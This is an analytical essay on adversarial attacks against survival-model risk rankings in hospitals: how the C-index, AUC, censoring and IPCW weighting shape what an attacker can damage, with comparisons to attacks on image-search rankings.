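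A small gap between two patients' risk scores also makes each flip less harmful. If a Cox model is exactly right, the patient with the higher score has the event first with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the gap, as Raykar, Steck and colleagues derive in *On Ranking in Survival Analysis* (2007). For a gap of 0.2, that is 55 percent. If an attacker flips such a pair without knowing the outcome, the chance that the order is right falls from 55 to 45 percent, so ten flips reduce the number of correctly ordered pairs by one on average. An attacker who knows which patient will have the event first can choose only pairs that the model orders correctly, so every flip reduces that number by one. Published attacks often use the true outcomes to compute their perturbations, so their results describe this better-informed attacker.

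### A measure with no useful gradient

FGSM and PGD need a gradient, and the C-index doesn't have a useful one. If patient 1's predicted time rises gradually from 3 months, the C-index stays at 1 until the prediction reaches patient 2's, at 4 months. It drops to 0.95 at the tie and to 0.9 just above 4 months, then stays there until 5 months. Between jumps the gradient is zero, so a gradient attack wouldn't change the input, and at a jump the gradient doesn't exist. Raykar and colleagues describe maximizing the C-index as a discrete optimization problem that takes a lot of computation to solve, and minimizing it is no easier.

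The usual way around this is to replace each jump with a smooth slope. Let d be the gap of a pair, positive if the pair is in the right order and negative if it is not. The sigmoid loss is

L = average over pairs of 1 / (1 + exp(d/τ))

A pair ordered correctly by a wide margin contributes almost 0 to L, a pair ordered wrongly by a wide margin almost 1, and a tie exactly ½. The temperature τ sets how steeply the contribution changes between 0 and 1. Chen, Wang and Wang prove that L approaches 1 − C as τ shrinks. They minimize L to train survival models, and *Boosting the concordance index for survival data* (2013) had already used the same smoothing to fit linear ones. An attacker would maximize L by changing the patients' covariates instead of the model's weights.

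Choosing the temperature involves a trade-off. At τ = 0.1, the loss is very close to 1 − C, but a pair one month apart has a gradient about 4,000 times smaller than a pair 0.1 months apart, so the attack concentrates on near-ties and hardly responds to other pairs. At τ = 1, more distant pairs have a usable gradient, but the loss is a poor guide to the order. It is 0.155 for the five clean predictions, although every pair is ordered correctly. Squeezing the predictions to 4.8, 4.9, 5, 5.1 and 5.2 raises it to 0.45 without changing the order. Because the loss can rise this much while the order stays the same, the C-index must be computed after the attack to show that the order was spoiled.

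*Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares five other smooth losses by the weight each puts on a pair during training, which depends on the gap d. The table applies the paper's formulas to three example gaps, with the margin set to 1 for losses that have one, and adds the sigmoid loss at τ = 1.

| Loss for one pair | Weight if wrong by 2 | Weight if right by 0.5 | Weight if right by 3 |
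|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − d) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared hinge, max(0, 1 − d)² | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Square, (1 − d)² | 6 | 1 | −4 |
| Logistic, log(1 + exp(−d)) | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Exponential, exp(−d) | 7.39 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(d)) | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Chen, Yang and colleagues favour the squared hinge for training. Of their five losses, only this one gives mistakes weight in proportion to their severity and gives no weight to pairs the model already separates well. An attacker needs nearly the opposite, because a pair that is already wrong by 2 can't lower the C-index any further, yet the squared hinge would put most of the effort there. The pair worth attacking is the one that is right by 0.5, and only the sigmoid loss gives it the largest weight. With the square loss, an attacker could even raise the loss by pulling a correctly ordered pair further apart,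 which explains the −4.

The logistic loss is exactly the loss that Kvamme and colleagues use to train CoxCC with one control per event, so an attacker who maximizes that training loss is already running a pairwise attack.

The choice of training loss seems to make little difference to the final order. Raykar and colleagues found that two smooth bounds on the C-index and the ordinary Cox likelihood did about equally well on medical data. Chen, Wang and Wang reached a similar result on 18 datasets. The losses did differ in how closely they followed the C-index during training, with a rank correlation of about 0.98 for the sigmoid loss and 0.4 for the squared hinge. This doesn't prove that the sigmoid loss makes the strongest attack, since neither team tested attacks. But an attacker with a small perturbation budget has little room for changes that leave every pair in the same order.

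### Two classes and the AUC

Researchers have studied attacks on an order more closely for classifiers than for survival models. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is the C-index for outcomes with only two values. For survival data, the AUC at time t compares patients who had the event by t with those who had it later. Under the predictions 4, 3, 7, 6, 5, the five-patient example has a C-index of 0.6 but an AUC of 1 at 5 months, because this AUC covers only the six pairs that can't be reversed without changing a label.

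The ROC curve plots the share of positives that a classifier catches against the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, with one point for each threshold. As *Efficient line search for optimizing Area Under the ROC Curve* (2024) explains, adding a constant to every score only moves the classifier to another point on the same curve. This is the two-class counterpart of adding 10 months, since labels flip but the AUC stays the same.

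Hou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *AdAUC*, illustrate the difference with an attack that cuts accuracy from 0.8 to 0.6 but raises the AUC from 0.714 to 0.762. These figures fit a set of ten examples, three of them positive, in which the attack increases the number of correctly ordered pairs from 15 to 16 out of 21. Accuracy falls by 0.2 if two correctly classified examples near the threshold cross it, even if the order of the scores doesn't change. Hou and colleagues conclude that training on examples built to lower accuracy may not protect the AUC.

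Their illustration is only a diagram, but their experiments show how badly standard attacks can damage the AUC. They trained image classifiers on photographs (CIFAR-10) and handwritten digits (MNIST), with about one positive for every nine negatives, and then attacked them. The table gives the AUC before and after 20 steps of PGD.

| Training | Photographs, clean | Photographs, attacked | Digits, clean | Digits, attacked |
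|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.726 | 0.004 | 0.974 | 0.0002 |
| Adversarial, classification loss | 0.683 | 0.432 | 0.955 | 0.882 |
| Adversarial, AUC loss | 0.753 | 0.528 | 0.985 | 0.932 |

Training for the AUC helped. On the photographs, however, most of the gain was already present before any attack, and an AUC of 0.528 under attack is barely better than chance.

Ordinary attacks work so well here because flipping labels and spoiling the AUC hardly conflict when there are only two classes. For both goals, an attacker lowers the scores of positives and raises those of negatives. The goals diverge when the attack stops as soon as a label flips, as it could in the diagram, but a full-strength attack on one also serves the other.

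Hou and colleagues give a different reason for treating the AUC separately. Every positive is paired with every negative, so they argue that nobody can find the worst perturbation for one example without going through all the others. They solve this by using the square loss, for which the average over all pairs equals

(1 − a + b)² + variance of the positive scores + variance of the negative scores

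where a and b are the average scores of the positives and negatives. Given the averages, each example can then contribute separately.

This is useful for training the model, but the coupling matters less for the attack than they suggest. Their scores lie between 0 and 1, and in that range the loss for a pair falls as the positive's score rises relative to the negative's. The worst case is therefore the lowest possible score for each positive and the highest possible for each negative, whatever the scores of the other examples.

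An attack on an order with many levels, such as survival times, has to consider the whole cohort, because a patient's own label doesn't determine which way to move that patient's predicted time. In the five-patient example, patient 3 should come after patients 1 and 2 but before patients 4 and 5. Raising patient 3's predicted time helps to spoil the pairs with patients 4 and 5 but makes the pairs with patients 1 and 2 harder to spoil. The better direction depends on the other four patients' predicted times and how far the attacker can move them.

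### The cheap attack on the rare class

Rare outcomes offer the attacker an additional opening. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *DRAUC*, consider one positive example with a score of 0.99 and 99 negatives with a score of 0.01. The AUC is 1. The attacker's budget is the average squared change over all 100 examples, so a large change to one example costs little if the others hardly move. Moving the positive down to 0.0198 and every negative up to 0.0198 removes the whole difference between the classes. In general, if a share p of examples is positive, the cost is

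p(1 − p) × (difference between the two scores)²

which is small when p is small. In this example it is about 0.0095. (The paper prints 0.009702, which leaves out the square.) About 99 percent of the cost goes on the single positive.

Dai and colleagues say that this attack takes the AUC from 1 to 0. It actually makes every pair a tie, and the usual rule counts each tie as 0.5, so the AUC falls to 0.5. A tiny further change would put the positive below all the negatives and take the AUC to 0, so the conclusion that a small budget can ruin the AUC holds.

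This result depends on averaging the budget. If each example could move by at most a fixed ε, the attacker would need ε above 0.49, half the gap, however rare the positives were. The averaged budget suits an attacker who can completely rewrite a few records, while the fixed limit suits one who can slightly alter many.

A rare positive is useful to the attacker because it is in so many pairs. The single positive above is in all 99. In a survival cohort with no censoring, every patient is in the same number of pairs, so no patient offers this advantage. Censoring restores it, because every permissible pair needs a patient whose event was observed.

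Dai and colleagues give positives and negatives separate budgets during training, so that the simulated attacker can't use the whole budget on the rare class. They tested this defence on noisy and blurred images, not on deliberate attacks. For the smaller of two networks, with one positive per hundred training images, it raised the AUC on corrupted photographs from 62.5 percent under ordinary training to 66.1 percent. With one positive in five, it raised the AUC on corrupted photographs from 86.2 to 89.5 percent but lowered it on clean ones from 95.7 to 93.8 percent.

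Work on the AUC under attack has continued. *Closing the Approximation Gap of Partial AUC Optimization* (2025) cites a successor to AdAUC that uses "loss-agnostic perturbations", and a method meant to withstand noisy and adversarial samples. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) lists adversarial training among the established uses of AUC-based losses. All of this work concerns labels, so the problem of the patient in the middle doesn't arise.

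### Whether large errors disorder the list anyway

An attack can make large errors without disordering the list, as the attack that added 10 months shows. Small errors do limit how badly the list can be disordered, though. If no prediction is off by more than e months, the model can't misorder two patients whose events are more than 2e months apart.

That attack moved all five predictions together, which an attacker who maximizes the error would not usually do. Suppose the attacker can instead move each prediction by up to 3 months, in whichever direction makes the error largest. Patient 1's prediction is already too late, so it goes up, while those of patients 3, 4 and 5 are too early, so they go down. Patient 2's is exactly right and could go either way. If it goes up, the predictions become 6, 7, 2, 3 and 4 months, the mean error is 4.4 months and the C-index is 0.4. The predictions for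 patients 3, 4 and 5 stay in the right order among themselves because they all move down by 3 months.

With the same limit of 3 months, an attacker who cared only about the order could produce 6, 5.5, 5, 4.5 and 4. This gives a C-index of 0 with a mean error of only 3.2, so the attack with the larger error does less damage to the order.

Something similar happened to a real model. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues attacked models that predict the onset of acute kidney injury, and their results include a case in which every patient's event was observed. On DeepHit, their own attack raised the mean error from 2.06 to 3.91 and lowered the C-index from 0.559 to 0.481. An attack that they adapted from text classification produced a smaller mean error, 3.04, but a slightly lower C-index, 0.451. On CoxCC, their own attack more than doubled the mean error, from 1.83 to 3.93, while the C-index fell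 only from 0.549 to 0.455. (The paper's table has the C-indices for DeepHit and N-MTLR one column out of place. The three cases that include censored patients must share one clean value, which shows where each figure belongs.)

The objection is still partly right. On the other three models, including CoxCC, the attack with the largest error also did the most damage to the order, and large errors that are unrelated to one another will push any list toward a random order. But the size of the error isn't a reliable estimate of the damage to the order, which has to be measured directly.

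### Reversed lists and random lists

A C-index of 0 sounds like the complete loss of information, but it isn't. The documentation that CamDavidsonPilon (2018), the developer of the Python survival library lifelines, wrote for its C-index function describes 0 as "perfect anti-concordance" and explains that multiplying the predictions by −1 turns it into 1. Reading a list from the bottom up changes a C-index of C into 1 − C. The worst result for someone free to read the list either way is 0.5, where reversing it gains nothing. (A list that scores 0.5 may still be correctly ordered within some group of patients, but a reader would have to know which group.)

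Analysts sometimes reverse a ranking by accident. In *help Dxy and C-index calculation*, Harrell (2011), who introduced the C-index, told an R user puzzled by a Cox model's negative rank correlation to negate the correlation. A Cox model outputs risk, and higher risk means shorter survival. An analyst who has made this mistake would suspect a sign error on seeing a C-index of 0.06.

Some attacks that sharply lower the C-index leave much of the information in the ranking, where reversing the order can recover it. CoxCC's attacked C-index of 0.455 becomes 0.545 when the ranking is reversed, almost the same as its clean value of 0.549. In the whole cohort, which includes censored patients, the same attack lowered DeepHit's C-index from 0.653 to 0.064. Reversing that ranking gives 0.936, far above the clean value. The attack itself added the extra information, because Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues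 separated the observed patients from the censored ones and sorted the observed patients by their true event times before deciding where to move each one. The reversed ranking therefore reflects the recorded outcomes as well as the model's predictions. The image experiments show the same effect. Reversing the attacked scores for photographs would raise the AUC from 0.004 to 0.996, compared with a clean value of 0.726.

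A reversed list does more harm than a random one for as long as the hospital trusts it. With two beds and five patients, a reversed list gives the beds to the two least urgent patients, while a random list gives the two most urgent patients an average of 0.8 beds between them. The hospital needs patient outcomes to detect the reversal, and it gets those only after it has assigned the beds. Even then, turning the list around works only if the attack reached nearly every patient. If the attack reversed the order for half the patients and left the rest alone, turning the whole list around would correct the order within the attacked half but reverse it within the other.

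An attacker who wants immediate harm should therefore aim for a C-index of 0, and one who wants the model to be useless even after the attack is discovered should aim for 0.5. The second aim can be much easier to achieve. A model with a clean C-index of 0.55, like CoxCC here, falls to 0.5 if the attack makes it misorder just one more comparable pair in twenty.

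## How censoring limits and directs the attacker

Most of the examples so far gave every patient a known event time, but hospital data rarely include one for everyone. In the test set that Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues attacked, 2,984 of the 3,549 patients were censored. Only pairs whose true order is known count toward the C-index, so censoring leaves fewer pairs that an attacker can use to lower it. For many patients, the attacker can lower the C-index only by changing the prediction in one direction.

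### Which pairs count

The five patients below are new, though they reuse the letters A to E. The last column gives the predictions of an invented model.

| Patient | Recorded time (months) | Event flag | Predicted time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| E | 9 | 1 | 8 |

The pair A–B is permissible because A had the event at 3 months, when B was still event-free, so A came first whatever happened to B later. B–C is not permissible, because B left at 5 months and could have had the event at 6 months or at 60. D left before anyone had the event, so we can't place D relative to the others. Only four of the ten pairs are permissible: A–B, A–C, A–E and C–E.

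Harrell's formula for the C-index expresses this rule through the event flag of the earlier patient:

C = Σ eᵢ · 1(tᵢ < tⱼ) · [ 1(T̂ᵢ < T̂ⱼ) + ½ · 1(T̂ᵢ = T̂ⱼ) ] / Σ eᵢ · 1(tᵢ < tⱼ)

Both sums run over all ordered pairs (i, j), T̂ is the predicted time, and 1(…) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula uses only the flag eᵢ of the patient with the shorter recorded time, so the other patient may be censored. The invented model orders all four permissible pairs correctly, so C = 1.

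The formula printed in the *SurvAttack* paper has the later patient's flag in the numerator. For these five patients, it would count seven correct pairs out of four permissible ones, giving a C-index of 1.75. The paper states the rule correctly in words and none of its results exceeds 1, so this is probably a misprint.

### Which way to move each patient

The next table shows the most that an attacker can lower the C-index by changing one patient's predicted time.

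| Patient | Permissible pairs | Harmful direction | Lowest C-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A–B, A–C, A–E | later | 0.25 |
| B | A–B | earlier | 0.75 |
| C | A–C, C–E | either | 0.75 |
| D | none | neither | 1 |
| E | A–E, C–E | earlier | 0.5 |

A censored patient can only be the longer-lived member of a permissible pair. Raising that patient's predicted time may correct a wrongly ordered pair but can't disorder a correct one, so only lowering it can reduce the C-index. For patient C, a change in either direction can reduce the index, because C should come after A but before E. E's event was observed, but nobody outlasted E, so only lowering E's predicted time can reduce the index, as with a censored patient.

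Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues' attack follows this rule, but their random baseline illustrates it better. When they randomly edited only censored patients' records, the C-index rose for all four models, from 0.711 to 0.742 for CoxCC, 0.693 to 0.781 for DeepSurv, 0.624 to 0.700 for N-MTLR and 0.653 to 0.792 for DeepHit (the last two after correcting misplaced columns). Randomly editing only observed patients' records lowered it for all four. Both results make sense if the edits mostly lengthened the predicted times.

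D is in no permissible pair, so an attacker could raise D's predicted time from 5 months to 50 and the C-index would still be 1. But D may have had the event at 2.1 months, before anyone else, and might have needed a bed more than A did. Raising B's predicted time would also leave the C-index at 1. The C-index can therefore fall when an attack makes a censored patient look too urgent, but never when it makes that patient look less urgent than they are. In a cohort that is 84 percent censored, the C-index can't detect understated urgency for most patients.

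### Changing one event flag

A single wrong flag can change the set of permissible pairs a lot, even if the recorded times, the predictions and all other flags stay the same.

| Changed flag | Permissible pairs | C-index |
|---|---|---|
| none | A–B, A–C, A–E, C–E | 1 |
| A becomes censored | C–E | 1 |
| B becomes observed | the original four, B–C, B–E | 1 |
| C becomes censored | A–B, A–C, A–E | 1 |
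| D becomes observed | the original four, D–A, D–B, D–C, D–E | 0.875 |
| E becomes censored | the original four | 1 |

Changing D's censoring flag has the largest effect. If D had the event at 2 months, D would be the earlier patient in four pairs, and the model would get one of them wrong because it predicts 5 months for D and 4 for A. An attacker would then do harm by making D's predicted time later. If B's event were observed, moving B's predicted time in either direction could do harm.

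A false censoring flag can also hide an attack. Suppose someone raises A's predicted time to 10 months, which lowers the C-index to 0.25. If they also mark A as censored, C–E is the only comparable pair left and the C-index returns to 1. Changing the flag deliberately requires access to the outcome records used to evaluate the model, which is separate from access to its inputs, but a clerical error could have the same effect.

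### Two kinds of permissible pair

In some permissible pairs both patients are observed, while in others the longer-lived patient is censored. Alabdallah, Ohlsson and colleagues (2022), in *The Concordance Index Decomposition*, compute a C-index for each kind. If p is the share of permissible pairs in which both patients are observed, the total is a weighted average:

C = p · C(observed–observed) + (1 − p) · C(observed–censored)

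Alabdallah and colleagues write it as a harmonic mean instead:

1/C = α / C(observed–observed) + (1 − α) / C(observed–censored)

Here α is the share of correctly ordered pairs in which both patients are observed. The two forms agree, but the first is more convenient for studying attacks because an attack on the inputs can't change p, whereas α changes as pairs flip. The harmonic form also divides by zero if an attack reverses every pair of one kind.

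Among the five patients, A–B is the only observed–censored pair, so p = 0.75. Either moving B before A or moving C after E lowers the total to 0.75. Moving B lowers the observed–censored part to 0 and leaves the observed–observed part at 1, while moving C lowers the observed–observed part to 0.67 and leaves the observed–censored part at 1.

Models that haven't been attacked can also have similar overall concordance but differ in which pairs of patients they order well. On breast-cancer data, Alabdallah and colleagues found an overall concordance of 0.639 for the Cox model and 0.640 for DeepHit. DeepHit was better at ordering patients with observed events among themselves (0.592 against 0.560) but worse at ordering them against censored patients (0.668 against 0.687).

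With heavy censoring, the total can fall only slightly even if an attack completely reverses the order of the observed patients. In a study of Wilms tumour, a childhood kidney cancer, 86 percent of patients were censored. The Cox model scored 0.729 overall, with 0.564 for observed–observed pairs and 0.743 for observed–censored pairs. These figures imply that p is only about 0.08. If an attack made the model rank every observed–observed pair wrongly without changing the other pairs, the total would fall only to about 0.68. On data from seriously ill hospital patients, where 32 percent were censored and p is about 0.53, the same attack would lower the Cox model's total from 0.843 to about 0.41.

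Observed–censored pairs are also easier to attack. The observed patient always comes first, so the attacker can lengthen every observed patient's predicted time and shorten every censored patient's. The censoring flag alone determines the direction, as a label does in an attack on the AUC, so no patient in the middle has to be moved both ways.

This probably explains much of the collapse in the kidney-injury experiments. The 565 observed patients form about 159,000 pairs among themselves and up to 1.69 million with the censored patients. If half of the pairs with censored patients are permissible, reversing all of those would take CoxCC's C-index from 0.711 to about 0.09, without changing the order of the observed patients among themselves. The actual attack on the whole cohort took it to 0.084. The same attack did far less damage when every patient was observed. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues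 don't split the whole-cohort result by the two kinds of pair, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage was to the order of the observed patients. Studies that attack censored cohorts should report the results for both kinds.

### Weighting for censoring

Harrell's index depends on which patients were censored as well as on the model. A pair whose first event comes late is less likely to be permissible, because either patient may be censored before then. These late pairs also tend to be harder to order, since many high-risk patients have already had the event and those who remain are more alike. In a scikit-survival simulation of 1,000 patients, Harrell's index began to overestimate the true concordance at about 49 percent censoring.

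The usual correction is inverse probability of censoring weighting (IPCW). Let G(t) be the probability that a patient is still uncensored at time t. When the first event in a pair happens at t, we can see the order only if both patients are still uncensored, which has probability G(t)². *On the C-Statistics for Evaluating Overall Adequacy of Risk Prediction Procedures* (Uno, Cai and colleagues, 2009) therefore weights each permissible pair by 1/G(tᵢ)², where tᵢ is the earlier patient's event time. A pair with a one-in-four chance of being seen counts four times, once for itself and once for each of three similar pairs that censoring hid. The correction assumes that censoring is unrelated to both the event times and the covariates.

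Estimating G for the five patients means treating censoring as the event. When D left at 2 months, four of the five remained, so G fell to 0.8. When B left at 5 months, two of the three under observation remained, so G fell to 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53. The three pairs in which A comes first each get a weight of 1/0.8² = 1.56, and C–E gets 1/0.53² = 3.52. C–E accounts for 43 percent of the index instead of 25 percent.

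| Attack on one patient | Harrell's C-index | Weighted C-index |
|---|---|---|
| A moves after everyone | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| B moves before A | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| C moves before A | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| C moves after E | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| E moves before A | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The best single target changes from A to E. For C, going earlier or later used to do equal damage, but going later now does much more.

The weights can become extreme when few patients remain uncensored. If G has fallen to 0.1, each pair whose first event comes at that point counts 100 times, so an attack on a few late patients could badly distort the index. Uno and colleagues prevent this by counting only pairs whose first event comes before a chosen time limit. With a limit of 6 months, the pair C–E drops out of the example, and the attacker can use C to damage the index only by moving C earlier.

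The weighting often makes little difference on clean data. For 3,087 people in the Framingham Heart Study, the ordinary index was 0.75, and Uno and colleagues' version was very similar with limits of 8, 10 and 12 years. With a limit of 14 years, the weighted estimate had a much larger standard error. But an attacker can concentrate on the late pairs, so the two indices may disagree after an attack even if they agree on clean data.

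The measured effect of an attack also depends on the software used to compute the C-index. In *The C-index Multiverse*, Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2025) compared implementations in R and Python and found that scikit-survival's weighted index has no time limit by default. The pysurvival package reports the larger of C and 1 − C, so a model would appear excellent even if an attack had almost completely reversed its risk ranking.

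Some versions estimate G from the covariates. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), for example, estimates a separate censoring curve for each group of patients. An attacker who altered a patient's recorded group could then change a pair's weight as well as its predicted order.

Sierra and colleagues also describe a marginal C-index, which fills in a best guess for each censored patient's event time and gives less weight to guesses for patients who left early. In the example, the average event time among patients who get past 5 months is 8 months, so the best guess for B falls between the event times of C and E. Raising B's predicted time above E's would count as an error. So the rule that only lowering a censored patient's predicted time reduces the score holds for Harrell's index and for Uno and colleagues' index, but not for the marginal C-index.

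### Outcomes that lie in the future

When a hospital ranks its patients, none of them has had the event or been censored yet, so their recorded times and flags don't exist. An attacker tampering with live records therefore can't tell which pairs will be permissible or which patients will be safe to ignore.

Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues assume that the attacker "knows which patients are more urgent", perhaps from a doctor's early judgement or a previous survival analysis. But their attack uses the event flags and true event times, which no doctor could know in advance. It is a realistic stress test on old records, where the outcomes are already known, but it overstates how much an attacker could change the C-index when the outcomes are still unknown.

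Without the outcomes, an attacker can treat the model's own clean order as the truth and try to reverse it. The natural measure of success is Kendall's τ between the clean and attacked predictions:

τ = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that flip) / (all pairs)

Kendall's τ includes every patient. The model originally ranks the five patients A, D, B, C, E. Raising D's predicted time to 20 months moves D to the end and flips three of the ten pairs, so τ falls from 1 to 0.4, while the C-index stays at 1.

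Completely reversing the clean order gives τ = −1, which would produce C-indices between 0.29 and 0.38 for the four models in the kidney-injury experiments. The published attack used the true outcomes and reached 0.06 to 0.08. Full reversal lowers the C-index less because it also corrects the pairs that the model had ranked wrongly. An attacker with a better model than the hospital's could reach a C-index between these two ranges.

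Kendall's τ measures how much the order changed, not how much harm the change did. If a model has a clean C-index of 0.55, reversing its entire ranking lowers the C-index by only 0.10. Kendall's τ also gives a pair of patients with nearly equal risks the same weight as a pair with very different risks.

An estimate by Gönen and Heller can account for those differences without outcomes. It calculates a Cox model's concordance from only the model's weights and the patients' covariates. For each pair, it uses the model's probability that the patient with the higher risk score has the event first, which is 0.73 when the scores differ by 1. If an attack reverses the pair and leaves a gap of 1 in the other direction, the attacked scores also give 0.73. No pair can contribute less than 0.5, so the estimate can't show that an attack has reversed the ranking. Estimating the damage requires taking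 the order from the attacked scores and the gap from the clean ones, which gives 0.27 for this pair, though the result is only as accurate as the clean model.

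## Moving one patient, swapping a pair and disordering a cohort

An attacker who wants a bed for one patient only needs to get that patient's risk score above the scores of the people who would otherwise get the bed. Another attacker may want to swap two patients in the ranking, or make the whole ranking useless. These goals require different perturbations, and a measure that detects one kind of damage can miss another.

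### Three sets of inequalities

Each goal is a set of inequalities between risk scores. In the table, g(xᵢ) is patient i's score before the attack and g(xᵢ′) is the score after it. Patients with higher scores rank nearer the top.

| Goal | What the attacker wants | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| Raise patient c | g(x_c′) > g(xⱼ) for every other patient j | n − 1 |
| Impose an order on k patients | g(x₁′) > g(x₂′) > … > g(xₖ′) | k(k − 1)/2 |
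| Disorder the cohort | g(xᵢ′) < g(xⱼ′) whenever i should come before j | up to n(n − 1)/2 |

With 100 patients, the first goal (moving one patient) has 99 inequalities, and the third (disordering the cohort) has up to 4,950. Swapping a pair is the second goal with k = 2, so it has only one inequality. SurvAttack pursues the third goal.

Raising one patient in the ranking is the simplest attack, because the highest score that the budget allows is the best choice for all 99 inequalities. If the score is a weighted sum and the budget allows it to rise by at most r, the patient can overtake everyone who was ahead by less than r.

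To impose an order on several patients, an attacker may have to raise some scores and lower others. With a weighted sum, the attacker can impose any order that reverses only pairs whose original scores are less than 2r apart. Suppose r is 0.1 and three patients score 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30. Every gap is under 0.2, so the attacker can produce any of the six orders. For example, changing the scores to 0.35, 0.375 and 0.40 reverses the list. If the third patient had scored 0.22, the gap to the first would be 0.23, and the attacker could produce only the three orders that keep the first patient ahead of the third.

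### Raising or lowering one image

Researchers worked out these distinctions for image search. A customer submits a photograph, called the query, and a shop ranks its product images, called the candidates, by their similarity to it. A neural network turns each image into a point, and the candidates closest to the query's point come first.

*Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) describes two attacks on rankings. In a candidate attack, a seller alters a product's image to promote their own product or demote a rival's. In a query attack, someone between the customer and the shop alters the customer's photograph. Of the two, the candidate attack resembles editing a patient's record.

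A candidate's rank changes in jumps, so it has no more useful gradient than the C-index does. Zhou and colleagues replace it with a sum over the inequalities. To raise candidate c, they minimize

L = sum over queries q and other images x of max(0, d(q, c′) − d(q, x))

where d is the distance between two points and c′ is the altered candidate. A term is positive as long as image x is closer to the query than c′ is, and zero once c′ has overtaken it. This is the triplet loss, which is commonly used to train such networks, without its usual margin. Projected gradient descent then searches for the perturbation.

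The same loss works for risk scores. Suppose patient D scores 0.4 and three others score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The loss for raising D's score is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.0. If the attack raises D's score to 0.65, the loss falls to 0.25 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.30, and D now ranks above the patient who scored 0.6.

With a single query, every term in the sum shrinks as the candidate approaches the query, so the attacker could minimize that one distance instead. The sum matters when the seller wants the image to rank high for several queries, since one image can't be close to all of them.

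Zhou and colleagues attacked every test image in their datasets, which included handwritten digits (MNIST) and eBay product photographs (Stanford Online Products). The table gives the average rank as a percentage of the list, where 0 is the top. Images to be raised start at about 50 because the queries were random. Those to be lowered start near the top.

| Attack | Digits, ε = 0.3, one query | Digits, ten queries | Products, ε = 0.01, one query | Products, ten queries |
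|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | 50 → 2.1 | 50 → 17.9 | 50 → 0.0 | 50 → 2.6 |
| Lower | 2.1 → 93.9 | 2.1 → 92.9 | 1.9 → 99.7 | 1.9 → 99.3 |

Changing pixels by 1 percent of their range was enough to move a product image to the top or bottom of the list. Lowering an image's rank for ten queries was almost as easy as for one, probably because all ten queries were close to the image, so it could move away from all of them at once.

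A hospital list has a single order, so the one-query columns are the closer comparison. But an attacker has far fewer values to change in a patient record with ten covariates than in a photograph with thousands of pixels.

The attacks were weaker when perturbations made for a small network were used on a larger one. They raised digits only from 50 to 31.3 percent in the ranking, where smaller percentages are nearer the top, and lowered them only from 2.1 to 9.3 percent.

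Altering a query changes its distance to every candidate, so a query attack also moves other results, a side effect that a candidate attack largely avoids. On the digits, an unrestricted query attack raised the chosen image from 50 to 0.2 percent of the way down the ranking but pushed the original five best matches down to an average of 33.6 percent. A customer would notice that the results no longer matched the photograph, so Zhou and colleagues add a penalty for displacing the best matches. With a penalty weight of 1, the chosen image reached 6.3 percent and the best matches stayed at 3.6 percent or better. With a weight of 10,000, the best matches hardly moved, but the chosen image rose only to 37.9 percent.

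The nearest medical equivalent of a query attack would be tampering with something that affects every patient, such as the calibration of a laboratory instrument. However, if a model ranks patients by a weighted sum, shifting every reading by the same amount would not change their order.

### Imposing an order on a few items

The attack in *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) changes only the order of the chosen products and leaves them near the top of the results. Customers click more often on the products they see first, so moving a rival's product from second to fifth place could reduce its sales without making the results look odd.

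The Order Attack breaks the chosen order into pairs, so five products give ten pairs. Each pair adds max(0, d(q′, a) − d(q′, b)) to the loss, where d is distance, q′ is the altered query, and product a should come before product b. A second term keeps all five products ahead of the rest of the catalogue.

One altered query has to satisfy all ten inequalities, which is sometimes impossible. If the points for three products lie on a straight line, no query can be closest to one end, next closest to the other end and farthest from the middle. An attacker who can edit each patient's record separately faces only the limit on the gaps between scores, not this geometric one.

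Zhou and colleagues ran 10,000 attacks for each setting. In each attack, they took a random image as the query and tried to put its top k results in a randomly chosen order. The table shows the results for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with positions counted from zero. Without an attack, half of the pairs are in the chosen order by chance.

| Items reordered | Pairs in the chosen order, ε = 2/255 | Pairs in the chosen order, ε = 16/255 | Mean position, before → after the larger attack |
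|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64% | 80% | 2.0 → 13.4 |
| 10 | 59% | 70% | 4.5 → 17.4 |
| 25 | 53% | 57% | 12.0 → 19.4 |

Keeping the products near the top made the attack much weaker. On the eBay photographs, with ε = 4/255, an attack that ignored position put 97 percent of pairs in the chosen order but pushed the five products roughly a thousand places down the list. With the second term at the strength Zhou and colleagues chose, the products stayed at an average position of about 5, but the attack put only 72 percent of pairs in the chosen order.

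They also attacked two commercial services as outsiders. The Chinese retailer JD's image search returns only the top 50 products, so they counted +1 for each pair in the chosen order and −1 for each pair in the wrong order or with a product missing. By submitting slightly different photographs and tracking this score, they put the top five results for one item of clothing into the order 1, 5, 4, 3, 2 after 200 queries. The attack had only narrow gaps to close, because the second to fifth products had started with similarity scores between 0.57 and 0.63.

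On Microsoft's Bing, with 100 queries per attack, the average score was 0.45 for five products, meaning about 73 percent of the pairs were in the order the attacker wanted. For 25 products it was 0.001, no better than a random order. These results show a practical danger only to short stretches of a list.

### One patient among a hundred

Suppose a model perfectly ranks 100 patients whose events were all observed, and a hospital gives its ten beds to the patients ranked highest. If an attacker moves the last patient to first place, that patient takes the bed of the patient who was tenth. The move reverses 99 of the 4,950 pairs, so the C-index falls by 99/4,950, from 1 to 0.98.

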